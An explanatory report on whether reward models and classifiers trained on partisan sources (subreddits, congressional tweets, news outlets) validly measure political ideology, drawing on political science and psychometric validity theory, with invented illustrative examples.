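# Construct validity of reward models that score political ideology

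## What an ideology reward model is

An ideology reward model reads a piece of text and returns one number, which its users take as the text's position between the political left and right. Companies that build chatbots train other reward models to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. A few researchers have applied the same method to politics, using text from sources with a known political lean, such as partisan forums, politicians' accounts and some news outlets. The main appeal is that nobody has to read a hundred thousand posts and judge how conservative each one is, because the source supplies the label.

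A community label records where a text came from or who wrote it. Texts from two political communities can differ in more than their politics, so it takes an argument to conclude that a text is right-wing because it resembles posts from a right-wing community. Whether that argument succeeds depends on construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended property.

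### A language model with one output

A language model normally takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To make a reward model, developers replace that last step with a small linear layer, which outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the model's final internal state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the usual construction. The number is taken at the end of the text, after the model has processed everything before it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. The final number is the text's score, written r(a) for a text a.

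The new layer starts with random weights, so at first the score means nothing. It acquires a meaning from comparisons. Somebody supplies pairs of texts with a winner marked in each, and the Bradley–Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired contests, turns two scores into a prediction about the pair:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

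The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a scores 1.2 and b scores 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a wins. Training makes many thousands of corrections to the weights to reduce the loss, −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), over the whole set of pairs. If a won, the loss on this pair is 0.31 and the weights barely change. If b won, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the two scores is nearly three times as large.

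The rule uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, so the scale has no zero point of its own. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) stress in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that each reward model sets its own scale. A margin of 1.0 from one model therefore cannot be compared with a margin of 1.0 from another.

The mathematics works with any rule for deciding which text is "preferred". In chatbot training, the preferred text is the answer that a person liked better. The rule could instead be that the preferred text is the one posted in r/Conservative.

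### Log-odds from a classifier

Researchers can also train a scorer without comparisons. For example, they can train a classifier to tell posts in r/Conservative from posts in r/democrats, two forums (subreddits) on Reddit. The classifier takes one post at a time and outputs a probability p that it came from r/Conservative. Just before its final sigmoid, the classifier computes the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can serve as r.

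The fit with Bradley–Terry is closer than an analogy. A post with p = 0.77 has log-odds of 1.2, and a post with p = 0.55 has log-odds of 0.2, the same two scores as before. Now suppose that exactly one of the two posts came from r/Conservative. The chance that it was the higher-scoring one is

(0.77 × 0.45) / (0.77 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.23) = 0.73

which is again σ(1.2 − 0.2). A well-calibrated forum classifier is therefore already a Bradley–Terry model, for the question "which of these two came from r/Conservative?"

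Classifiers have been used as rewards before. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews, then used its log-odds as the reward to train a small language model to continue passages from books in a way that scored as positive. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue more generally that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, which an ordinary binary classifier can do. The right order is enough for picking the best of a batch, but the spacing between scores also matters when a training method weighs the reward against something else.

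### What people do with the score

Ranking is the simplest use. A chatbot writes several candidate answers to one question, the scorer gives each a number, and the system keeps the highest-scoring answer without changing the chatbot.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes an answer, the scorer rates it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, because without one the policy would learn to write incoherent text that scores well.

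Auditing uses the scorer to measure a chatbot without changing it. An auditor collects the chatbot's answers to political questions, scores them, and compares the scores across topics, across chatbots, or before and after a change in training. Because the scores are the finding, auditing depends on what they mean more directly than any other use does.

### Community scorers, prompted judges and general preference models

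People use the phrase "political reward model" for three different things, and the one discussed here is a scorer that learns from community labels. Published examples are rare. The clearest, and possibly the only one that fits fully, comes from *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* by Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues (2025). They chose three subreddits to represent Left, Center and Right, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model for each ideology on pairs of texts from different subreddits. Each scorer is a version of ModernBERT, a text model with about 400 million parameters. They then used the scorers to help select answers from Llama 3.3, a chatbot model with 70 billion parameters.

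Nakamura and colleagues treat the scores as measures of ideology. On their scale from 0 to 5, a 5 from the Right scorer means that an answer is very much aligned with right-wing ideology, and a 0 means that it is apolitical. It is hard to see why training would give apolitical text the lowest scores, since a text apparently loses a comparison because it comes from a different subreddit, whatever its topic. The paper does not name the three subreddits or report any check of the scores against another measure of ideology. In the discussion section, they assume that the rewards have a descriptive, interpretable meaning. This assumption does not undermine the paper's aim, which is to make chatbot answers fit a user's goals with few expensive model calls, with politics as one of two test beds, but it would be a serious problem in an audit.

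The Reddit text came from a dataset that Kumar, Park and colleagues assembled for *COMPO* (2024) from 187 subreddits, including 63 political ones such as r/Conservative. Kumar and colleagues pair two comments on the same post and prefer the one that was posted later but got at least twice as many upvotes. A reward model trained on these pairs learns which comments a community upvotes, whereas the scorers of Nakamura and colleagues learn which community a text resembles. On held-out political pairs, the reward model of Kumar and colleagues picked the preferred comment only 63.4% of the time, and 64.2% when it was also given the subreddit's name, compared with 50% for guessing.

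Some similar models take their labels from news outlets or parties. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, collected about 260,000 news articles from ten outlets and labelled each one liberal or conservative according to its outlet. One classifier trained on these articles measured political bias in text from GPT-2, an early language model. A second classifier supplied the reward for steering GPT-2 towards text that the classifier could not assign to either side. Both the debiasing and its automatic evaluation therefore relied on the same labels, though Liu and colleagues also used human raters.

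In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fitted a classifier to the internal states of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled by party. The classifier scores a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam pushed the internal state along the classifier's direction while the model was writing, its completion of a sentence about Medicare for All changed from praise for a fairer system to "a nightmare for taxpayers". *The Neutral Mask* (2026) uses the same direction as a "partisan score" to compare Llama before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

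Few ideology scorers have been built as reward models, but classifiers that could serve as one are common. The reference list of *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) alone includes political classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all standard text models. By the log-odds argument, anyone can use such a classifier as a reward model without retraining it.

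A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that grades a text using a definition or rubric supplied by a researcher. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had models score candidate answers on dozens of separate criteria, including how far an answer develops liberal arguments and how far it develops conservative ones. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores. When they raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and trained three models on the top-scoring answers, all three moved to the right, even on topics left out of the training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has its judge place answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and gives the highest reward for a 3. A judge can misread its rubric, and its scores also reflect the associations it learned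 in training for words like "conservative". Still, critics can read and dispute the rubric, whereas a community scorer contains no written definition of ideology.

The remaining group consists of general preference models. Their builders wanted to measure answer quality and had no political purpose, and outsiders found the political lean afterwards. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used a language model to help write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic, and scored them with three open-source reward models. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. They then trained new reward models only on true and false statements, after removing the political content they could find, and the same lean appeared in 11 of 12 comparisons.

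*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores that seven reward models gave to survey answers with the answers of real demographic groups, and found the best match with people from the American South with less formal education. This does not directly contradict the previous study, which used slogans and measured ideology rather than region or education. But both studies include a model called UltraRM, and they give different impressions of whose views it favours. From here on, this report discusses prompted judges and general preference models only as comparisons, where they help show what is distinctive about scorers that learn from community labels.

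### A high score on an immigration answer

This example assumes that the earlier scorer accurately separates r/Conservative posts from r/democrats posts, even on posts outside its training data. A user asks a chatbot whether the country should admit more immigrants. The scorer gives the chatbot's four-paragraph answer a 1.2, which is higher than the score for most of the chatbot's other answers.

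An ideology reward model learns to estimate how much more probable it is that a text came from one forum than from the other. Its name suggests that a score of 1.2 means the chatbot's answer leans right, but that answer came from neither forum. It may have scored high because it argues for stricter limits, because it spends two paragraphs on border enforcement and posts in r/Conservative mention the border more often, or because chatbots and one of the forums share some habit of phrasing. The score would be 1.2 in each case, so the number alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

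## What "political ideology" means, and what it is not

Whether the immigration answer's score of 1.2 is a correct measure of ideology depends on how ideology is defined, and political scientists use at least three definitions. Some treat it as a connected set of beliefs, some as a position on one or more hidden dimensions, and some as a label that people choose for themselves. The choice of definition usually makes little difference when classifying a senator, but it often changes the result for an ordinary voter, and a reward model has to score text by both.

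### Beliefs that go together

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) preferred the term "belief system" to "ideology", which he thought people had used in too many ways. He defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes held together by some form of constraint, which roughly means that knowing some of a person's views helps us predict the others. For example, if someone opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension programme, we can guess that they also oppose steeply progressive income taxes. The more accurate such guesses are, the more constrained the beliefs are.

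Converse thought that most constraint among beliefs was social rather than logical. A few people assemble beliefs into packages, and everyone else learns from them "what goes with what", often without learning why. These packages also change over time. The American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of the small-town right when Converse was writing, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

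Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public. Across pairs of domestic issues, the average association between answers was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public, where 0 means no association. The average association between issue answers and party preference was 0.39 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public. Only about 2.5% of the public relied on an abstract scale, such as liberal to conservative, when they talked about parties and candidates. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working people, yet felt strongly that private business should run housing and electric power.

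These figures are more than sixty years old, and Americans' political attitudes have become more interconnected since. But the gap between candidates and the public still matters for a scorer trained on partisan forums. People who post about politics every day probably resemble Converse's candidates more than his public, so the opinions in their posts may be more closely connected than most people's are.

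### One number for two dimensions

Ideology can also be a latent position, which nobody observes directly but which affects many answers at once. In item response theory, a family of statistical models that testing companies also use to score exams, the chance that person i agrees with statement j is

P(i agrees with j) = σ(a_j θ_i − b_j)

Here σ is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley–Terry rule, θ_i is the person's position, b_j sets how hard the statement is to agree with, and a_j sets how strongly agreement depends on position. Researchers estimate θ_i, a_j and b_j from a table of answers. A person's position can be more than one number, and many researchers use two, one for economic issues (taxes, welfare, regulation) and one for social issues (abortion, religion, sexuality).

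Suppose right-wing positions are positive on both the economic and social dimensions. A libertarian who wants low taxes and few moral laws scores +1 on economics and −1 on social questions. An economically left-wing social conservative scores −1 and +1, and a moderate scores 0 on both. A single left–right score could combine the dimensions with weight w on economics and 1 − w on social questions. With w = 0.5, all three people score 0. With w = 0.8, the libertarian scores 0.6 and the social conservative −0.6. With w = 0.2, those two scores are reversed, though neither person's views have changed. In a community scorer, no researcher chooses the weights, because they come from whatever best separates the two forums.

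People who share a score of 0 can hold very different views, as an older Pew Research Center survey shows. Libertarians and economically left-wing social conservatives, whom Pew called populists, both leaned somewhat Republican. But 75% of libertarians said that society should accept homosexuality, compared with 23% of populists. Libertarians were thus closer to liberals (89%), and populists to conservatives (22%). Treier and Hillygus (2009), in *The nature of political ideology in the contemporary electorate*, found that people with such mixed views tend to call themselves moderate or answer "Don't Know", so they are also hard to identify with a single question.

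Psychological evidence also supports two dimensions. Feldman and Johnston (2014), as summarised in the psychology magazine In-Mind, found that people with a strong need for firm answers tend to be conservative on social questions but liberal on economic ones. If left and right were one dimension, a single trait should not push people in both directions along it. A single score loses less information when economic and social views are correlated, as they generally are among politicians. It would lose a lot on a chatbot's answer that recommends both free markets and open borders.

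### Ideology as a label

Many people call themselves conservative without holding conservative views on public policy. Political scientists call the label symbolic ideology and the views operational ideology. *Conflicted Conservatism* (Ellis and Stimson, 2012) reports that roughly one in three self-described conservatives in the United States holds liberal views on both economic and cultural matters. They nearly always outnumber those who hold conservative views on both. Almost nobody calls themselves liberal while holding conservative views. Ellis and Stimson use this asymmetry to rule out simple ignorance, since people who had confused the words would make the mistake in both directions.

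Other self-described conservatives are easier to explain. Some hold traditional religious and social views, or are conservative in their private lives, and use the same word for their politics. Ellis and Stimson say there is no such ready explanation for people whose views are liberal on both economic and cultural matters. *Ideology in America*, the book that includes that chapter, traces the mismatch in the public as a whole to attitudes on religion and culture and to how political elites frame issues. *Ideological Labels in America* (Claassen, Tucker and Smith, 2015) checked the mismatch separately on each of 14 issues and found conflicted conservatism in over 30% of Americans.

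A post that begins "As a lifelong conservative" and then asks for universal public healthcare is therefore not unusual. It is symbolically on the right but operationally on the left. A forum classifier might reasonably put a large positive weight on the opening words.

Operational ideology is the better target for scoring texts, because a text can argue for a political position but has no political identity of its own. A text's ideology is then the position that its claims and arguments support on the economic dimension, the social one or both, given what people in that country and period regard as left and right. Whether its choice of subject should also count is a harder question. Under this definition, many texts have no ideology. A recipe, for example, isn't centrist, and a good measure would leave it unscored, but a reward model returns a number for every text.

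### Party, stance, sentiment, slant and community

Several other properties usually correlate with ideology, and a scorer could measure any of them instead. Short invented texts help separate them.

Someone who writes "I've voted Republican since 2016, and it's time we taxed billionaires and gave everyone Medicare" is a Republican making a left-wing argument. In a survey for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Arm and Knee (2025) found that people who had joined the Republican coalition in the last two presidential elections were often much more progressive on policy than the party's core. Party loyalty can also change what people support. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) told survey respondents that Donald Trump backed a policy. Self-described conservatives were among the most likely to follow Trump, whether the policy was conservative or liberal.

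"Adults should be free to buy cannabis" is a stance, meaning a position on one issue. A socialist could write it, and so could a libertarian who wants to abolish the income tax. A stance is evidence about ideology to the extent that it predicts other stances, which is the constraint Converse described.

Sentiment is the general tone of a text, positive or negative, and it can differ from stance, which is whether the writer supports or opposes someone or something. A person who writes "I am furious about what they are doing to this judge" supports the judge, even though the tone is negative. In tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court, most people on both sides were angry, some about the sexual assault allegation and some about the delay. The correlation between tone and stance in a hand-labelled sample was 0.03, and classifiers that detected tone very well did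 little better than chance at telling supporters from opponents. In survey answers that mentioned Trump, the correlation was 0.51, and tone was a passable guide to stance. Because the correlation varies so much between collections of texts, testing sentiment as a substitute for stance on one collection gives little indication of how badly it will fail on another.

The sentence "The senator's bill would repeal the death tax" reports what a bill would do without arguing for anything. But many American readers would perceive a Republican slant in it because it uses "death tax", a hostile name for the tax on inheritances. Slant depends on the reader as well as the text, and someone who had never followed the debate might not perceive any.

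If someone posts "Mods, the link in today's megathread is broken again" in r/Conservative, the text gets the community label "right" even though it contains no politics. A classifier that labels it correctly has learned about the forum rather than about ideology.

### Texts, authors and groups

People call essays, authors and newspapers left-wing, but ideology is a different property in each. The difference hardly matters for an ordinary opinion column. In harder cases, a score can be right about one and wrong about another.

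| Invented text | Ideology of the text | What it suggests about the author |
|---|---|---|
| "'Property is theft!' the speaker shouted. About 300 people attended." | None, though the quoted slogan is far left | Almost nothing |
| "Great, another tax cut for billionaires. I'm sure it'll trickle down this time." | Left, because the praise is ironic | Probably left-wing |
| "Our Republican president promised to cut spending and ran up the debt instead. Conservatives should find someone better." | Right on economics | Probably conservative, possibly an opponent stirring up trouble |
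| "Fascist movements placed the nation above the individual and suppressed their opponents." | None, since it explains an ideology without arguing for one | Almost nothing |

The complaint about the president is the hardest text for a community scorer to place. Criticism of Republican leaders is presumably more common in r/democrats than in r/Conservative, so the wording could shift the score to the left even though the argument about spending belongs on the right. A scorer could misplace this text and still be excellent at guessing authors' politics in general, because most people who attack a Republican president are not disappointed conservatives.

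A scorer that is nearly useless for comparing single texts can still be very good at comparing authors by their average scores. If two authors' true positions differ by 0.5, and the scorer's errors on single texts are random with a standard deviation of 2, a comparison of one text from each author gives the more right-wing author the higher score only 57% of the time. If we average 400 texts from each, the random error in the difference between the averages shrinks to about 0.14, and the scorer will almost always put the authors in the right order. Averaging does not reduce errors that all of an author's texts share. If one author always writes in the clipped style of Twitter and the scorer mistakes that style for right-wing politics, the author's average score will be too far to the right however many tweets we include.

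Ideology labels usually describe authors or groups, but people usually read a reward model's score as describing a text. Party labels on tweets by members of Congress, for example, describe the members and are not direct evidence of the ideology of a tweet that congratulates a high-school football team.

### What readers see in Reddit posts

One remedy is to ask readers what a text's politics are. Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, studied how well readers agree. They collected posts from 24 political subreddits, 12 on each side, and inferred each poster's lean from the subreddits where that person was active. They then paired posts by left-leaning users with posts by right-leaning ones. Both posts in a pair mentioned the same politician, organisation, place or ideology in a similar context, so readers could rely less on topic. In total, 158 American crowdworkers judged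 630 pairs, with up to five people per pair. They chose the post more likely to come from someone on the left, or on the right.

Shen and Rosé measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.73 on easy pairs with blatant or extreme attitudes, which they used to screen out careless workers, and 0.39 on the main pairs. It was 0.43 among left-leaning workers, 0.37 among right-leaning workers, and 0.33 among those who identified with neither side, so sharing a political side did not raise agreement much.

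The workers' own politics affected their answers. Of the groups Shen and Rosé compared, left-leaning and right-leaning workers gave different majority answers most often, especially about prominent names such as Joe Biden and Nancy Pelosi. Part of the difference came from abusive posts. Workers were less likely to attribute abuse of an opponent to someone on their own side, so a right-leaning worker who read a vicious insult against Biden was less likely than a left-leaning one to call its author right-wing. This seems to reflect embarrassment about abusive people on their own side rather than a different understanding of conservatism.

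Shen and Rosé also tested a BERT-based model on the same pairs. It scored 69 out of 100 (on F1, a common measure of accuracy) at matching the labels based on subreddit activity, but only 57 at matching the readers' majority answers. Noise in the readers' answers probably explains only a small part of this gap, because the scores were 70 and 59 on the 459 pairs where at least three-quarters of readers agreed. The model seems to detect signs of where authors spend their time that readers don't use when they judge politics. Some of those signs could reflect real ideology that readers miss, so the result doesn't prove the readers right, but it shows that community activity and perceived slant are different targets, even after careful matching for topic.

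### Which senator is more conservative?

Crowdworkers may know too little about politics, but party activists should be better than almost anyone at telling one conservative from another. *Trump and the Shifting Meaning of “Conservative”* (Hopkins and Noel, 2022) reports three surveys of about 1,000 activists each, conducted during the 2016 election campaign. The activists saw the names of two US senators and said which was more liberal or more conservative. Hopkins and Noel used the Bradley–Terry method, which reward models also use for pairs of answers, to turn 9,030 of these comparisons into a score for each senator. In April 2021 they surveyed another 1,110 activists and added 14 prominent figures from outside the Senate, including Trump.

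The scores correlated with senators' voting records, but Hopkins and Noel, writing for the polling company YouGov, describe a pattern in the exceptions. In 2016, Jeff Flake and Ben Sasse had voted about as conservatively as Ted Cruz, but both had spoken out against Trump, and activists placed them well to the left of Cruz. Activists rated Tom Cotton and Jeff Sessions, the first senator to endorse Trump, as much more conservative than their votes. By 2021, activists rated Trump as more conservative than all but 10 of the 114 politicians on the list, even though in 2016 he had supported higher taxes on the rich and pledged to protect Social Security.

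The most striking case is Senator Pat Toomey, whom activists in the 2016 study rated among the 25 most conservative senators (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). He then voted to convict Trump in the second impeachment trial, and activists in 2021 saw him as a fairly liberal Republican, though Hopkins and Noel say he had not abandoned the policy views behind his earlier reputation. The two years are not fully comparable, because mostly Republican activists rated the Republicans in 2016, while activists from both parties rated everyone in 2021. Activists also declined 40% of the 2016 pairings because they did not know one or both senators, and less familiar senators tended to be placed nearer the centre. Neither problem easily explains why well-known critics of Trump moved left and well-known allies moved right within a single year's data.

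Amira's (2022) experiment in *Donald Trump's Effect on Who is Considered "Conservative"* gives more direct evidence. Amira varied whether a Republican candidate supported or criticised Trump while keeping the candidate's policies the same. According to PsyPost, support moved the candidate's perceived ideology 0.77 units to the right, and criticism moved it 0.38 units to the left.

The activists' disagreement with the voting records doesn't show that the activists were wrong, because senators can vote only on what reaches the floor and often vote with their party for strategic reasons. The activists placed Joe Manchin and Joe Donnelly, two Democrats who opposed abortion, to the right of Susan Collins, a Republican who supported abortion rights. Scores based on votes showed no such overlap between the parties, but the activists' placement seems quite defensible. Hopkins and Noel go further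 and suggest that conservative principles themselves may be changing. Converse's account allows for this, since people learn from political leaders which beliefs belong together, and a sufficiently influential leader can change the combination.

If the meaning of "conservative" had changed, though, people should also define the word differently. *Has Donald Trump changed the perceived meaning of "conservative"?*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that Trump influences which legislators and policies Americans see as conservative, but found only mixed evidence that their definitions changed after his first term. For now, the best reading is that pairwise judgments measure current reputation, which includes allegiance to prominent people but also depends in large part on policy positions.

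Comparing texts should leave less room for reputation than comparing two senators' names, because readers can see the arguments. But Shen and Rosé told their workers to treat trust in Bernie Sanders as a sign of the left and pro-Trump jargon as a sign of the right. Workers using cues like these could judge a post that only praises Trump to be more conservative than one that argues for lower taxes and attacks him. A reward model trained on many such answers would learn to score the praise higher, and the Bradley–Terry rule would fit those answers just as well as it fits judgments about tax policy.

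## What would show that a score measures ideology

A good fit to the training comparisons does not show what a reward model's score measures. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests in the early 1950s, because they had no direct measure of anxiety to check an anxiety test against, the way an employer could check a typing test against typing speed in the office.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed what became the standard approach for cases where researchers accept no single criterion as a full definition of the quality they want to measure. Researchers first write down what their theory implies about that quality, including what it should and should not be related to. Cronbach and Meehl call this set of statements a nomological network. The researchers then check whether the test scores behave as the network predicts.

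Their example is a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety goes further, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations are as useful as the high ones, because a test of ambition should correlate with career aims.

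Political ideology is a construct of this kind. The subreddit a post came from is a convenient criterion, but nobody would accept it as the definition of ideology.

### From a forum classifier to an ideology measure

Anyone who reads the forum scorer's output as ideology relies on four premises:

1. Posts in r/Conservative and r/democrats differ in ideology.
2. The scorer can tell the two forums apart on posts that were not in its training data.
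3. It tells them apart through the ideology that the posts express.
4. Those expressions mean the same thing in the texts that people now want to score, such as a chatbot's answers.

Developers usually report held-out accuracy, the share of unseen posts that a classifier assigns to the right forum. This figure supports only the second premise. A classifier could separate a cooking forum from a gardening forum just as accurately, so accuracy doesn't show that the forums differ in ideology. It also doesn't show whether the classifier works on chatbot answers, because the held-out posts come from the same two forums as the training posts.

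Why accuracy fails to support the third premise is easiest to see with a little algebra. Suppose that posts vary in only two ways, ideology c and informality z. Within each forum the two are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The average r/Conservative post is δ_c further right and δ_z more informal than the average r/democrats post. With equal numbers of posts from each forum, the best possible classifier has log-odds of

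r = δ_c c + δ_z z + constant

and its accuracy is Φ(½√(δ_c² + δ_z²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ_c is 1.5 and δ_z is 0.5, the accuracy is 79%. If we swap the two values, so that the forums differ mainly in informality, the accuracy is still 79%. But among posts from a single forum, the score's correlation with ideology falls from 0.95 to 0.32. More training data would not help, because both classifiers are already the best possible at the task they were given.

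### Six kinds of evidence

The remaining premises require other evidence. Psychologists distinguish several kinds, and each suggests a way to test the forum scorer.

| Evidence | What it shows | Test for the forum scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Repeated measurements agree | Retrain it on different posts from the same forums and see whether it ranks a chatbot's answers in the same order |
| Content | The measure covers the whole construct | Have experts check that the training posts include both economic and social arguments, from moderate to extreme |
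| Convergent | The score agrees with independent measures of the same construct | Compare its scores with the judgments of readers who don't know where each text came from |
| Discriminant | The score is distinct from measures of other constructs | Check that it doesn't simply follow incivility, length or topic |
| Known-groups | Groups that should differ do differ | Score newspaper columns by declared conservatives and declared liberals |
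| Predictive | The score anticipates an outcome that theory connects to the construct | See whether authors' average scores predict how they later vote in referendums |

Reliability is the easiest evidence to obtain and the least informative. A scorer with fixed weights normally gives the same text the same number every time, whether or not that number measures ideology.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate known-groups evidence with a scale of attitudes toward the church, on which church members and non-churchgoers scored differently. If the two groups had scored the same, that would have cast doubt on the scale. But Cronbach and Meehl add that too close a match between scores and groups also counts against a test, because some people attend church without much enthusiasm, so the groups ought to overlap. Similarly, r/Conservative contains dissenters, jokes and complaints about broken links, so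 a scorer that named the right forum 99% of the time would have to be using something besides ideology. Past some point, a rise in accuracy should make us less confident that the score measures ideology, even though machine-learning developers normally treat it as an improvement.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats all such evidence, along with the social consequences of using scores, as part of a single argument about what the scores mean. He says a measure can fail in two main ways. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or too broad and include something irrelevant, as when a test of subject knowledge is so hard to read that poor readers get low marks. The forum scorer could fail in both ways. If the training posts are mostly about immigration and culture, it will learn little about economic ideology, and it may also learn a lot of forum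 slang. Messick also holds that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores rather than to a test, so the same scorer could be valid for comparing Reddit users but not for comparing chatbots.

Cronbach and Meehl point out that a measure can become better than the criterion it started from. People first checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, but today they trust the thermometer more. A scorer trained on crude forum labels might likewise become a better guide to ideology than the labels are. But people came to trust thermometers because of other results, such as samples of the same material melting at nearly the same reading and, eventually, a theory that explained why mercury expands with heat. A forum scorer would need comparable successes outside the two forums.

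### Ideology and incivility, measured twice

Convergent evidence can be misleading without discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. To separate the two, researchers have to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

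The numbers in the next table are invented. The forum scorer rates several hundred posts for ideology, with higher scores further right. A second scorer, trained on one strictly moderated forum and one loosely moderated forum, rates the same posts for incivility. Human raters judge both properties from the text alone. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

| | Ideology (scorer) | Incivility (scorer) | Ideology (raters) | Incivility (raters) |
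|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology (scorer) | (0.95) | | | |
| Incivility (scorer) | 0.70 | (0.95) | | |
| Ideology (raters) | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.60) | |
| Incivility (raters) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.60) |

The scorer's ideology scores correlate at 0.45 with the raters' judgments of ideology, which would be respectable convergent evidence on its own. This is slightly higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (0.40 and 0.25), as Campbell and Fiske require. But they also expect a measure to agree better with another measure of the same trait than with a measure of a different trait that uses the same method. The scorer fails this test because its ideology scores correlate much more strongly with its own incivility scores (0.70) than with the raters' judgments of ideology (0.45).

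The raters saw only a weak connection between right-wing views and rudeness in this sample, with a correlation of 0.20, although the right-wing posts may really be ruder. Random error in the ratings makes that figure too low. We can correct for the error by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This raises 0.20 to 0.33 and 0.45 to 0.60, but it also raises 0.70 to 0.74, so the problem remains.

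After the same correction, the ideology scorer correlates 0.53 with the raters' judgments of incivility, well above the 0.33 expected from the raters' own judgments of ideology. The incivility scorer correlates 0.33 with rated ideology, as expected. So the ideology scorer has probably learned to score rude text as more right-wing, but the incivility scorer has not learned to score right-wing text as ruder. The two scorers may also share biases, particularly if both started from the same language model.

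Campbell and Fiske's last requirement is that the traits show the same pattern of correlations whichever method is used. Testing this takes at least three traits. They found that real measures often did badly. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 with each other, while their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. If the forum scorer did similarly badly, 1.2 could not be read as measuring ideology alone, though many other measures have the same problem.

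Human raters are not a perfect standard either, because they and a forum scorer could share a political stereotype. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read speed-dating transcripts and judged how attracted the daters were. Their judgments correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both apparently took negative words as signs of rejection, although in these transcripts such words weakly predicted attraction. In another study that Pita cites, GPT-4 identified political affiliation with 93% accuracy, partly by treating Bible quotations as a conservative signal. Many human readers would probably do the same, but their agreement with the model would not show that a Bible quotation is a right-wing argument.

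Agreement between two scorers is stronger evidence of validity when their methods differ more. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum that runs from agreement between very similar methods to agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two scorers trained on the same subreddits falls near the reliability end.

### Does ideology cause the score?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) say a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score. They reject the idea that validity consists in a pattern of correlations. In *Validity and Truth*, they point out that if measuring something only meant correlating with it, every test would to some extent measure everything it correlates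 with.

Suppose right-wing posters in our two forums nearly always use double exclamation marks and left-wing posters almost never do. If a scorer only counted exclamation marks, its scores would correlate with readers' judgments of ideology and separate the known groups. It would still not measure the ideology of a text, because reversing a post's argument without changing the punctuation would leave the score the same. The causal view thus suggests testing the third premise directly by changing a text's position while keeping its wording as similar as possible, then changing the wording while keeping the position, and seeing which change moves the score.

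Under the causal definition, even the exclamation-mark counter might qualify as a valid test of authors' ideology. Conservatives may join r/Conservative because of their ideology and pick up the exclamation marks there, in which case their ideology indirectly causes the score. The counter might then be acceptable for comparing Reddit users, but it wouldn't help with a chatbot, because a chatbot hasn't joined either forum.

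Borsboom and colleagues also require the attribute to exist. If the economic and social weights of a left–right scale depend on which two forums a developer happened to choose, the scale may not correspond to any single attribute. In that case, the remedy would be to train separate economic and social scorers.

The two views work well together in practice. The third premise is a causal claim, so the causal view defines what must be true for it to hold, and the older methods provide many of the ways to check it. The fourth premise requires measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing in two settings.

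### Is prediction enough?

Some psychologists thought constructs were unnecessary. Cronbach and Meehl quote Anne Anastasi, who wrote in 1950 that claiming a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation". A present-day version of her objection would be that the forum scorer predicts something useful, and that it doesn't matter whether that thing should be called "ideology".
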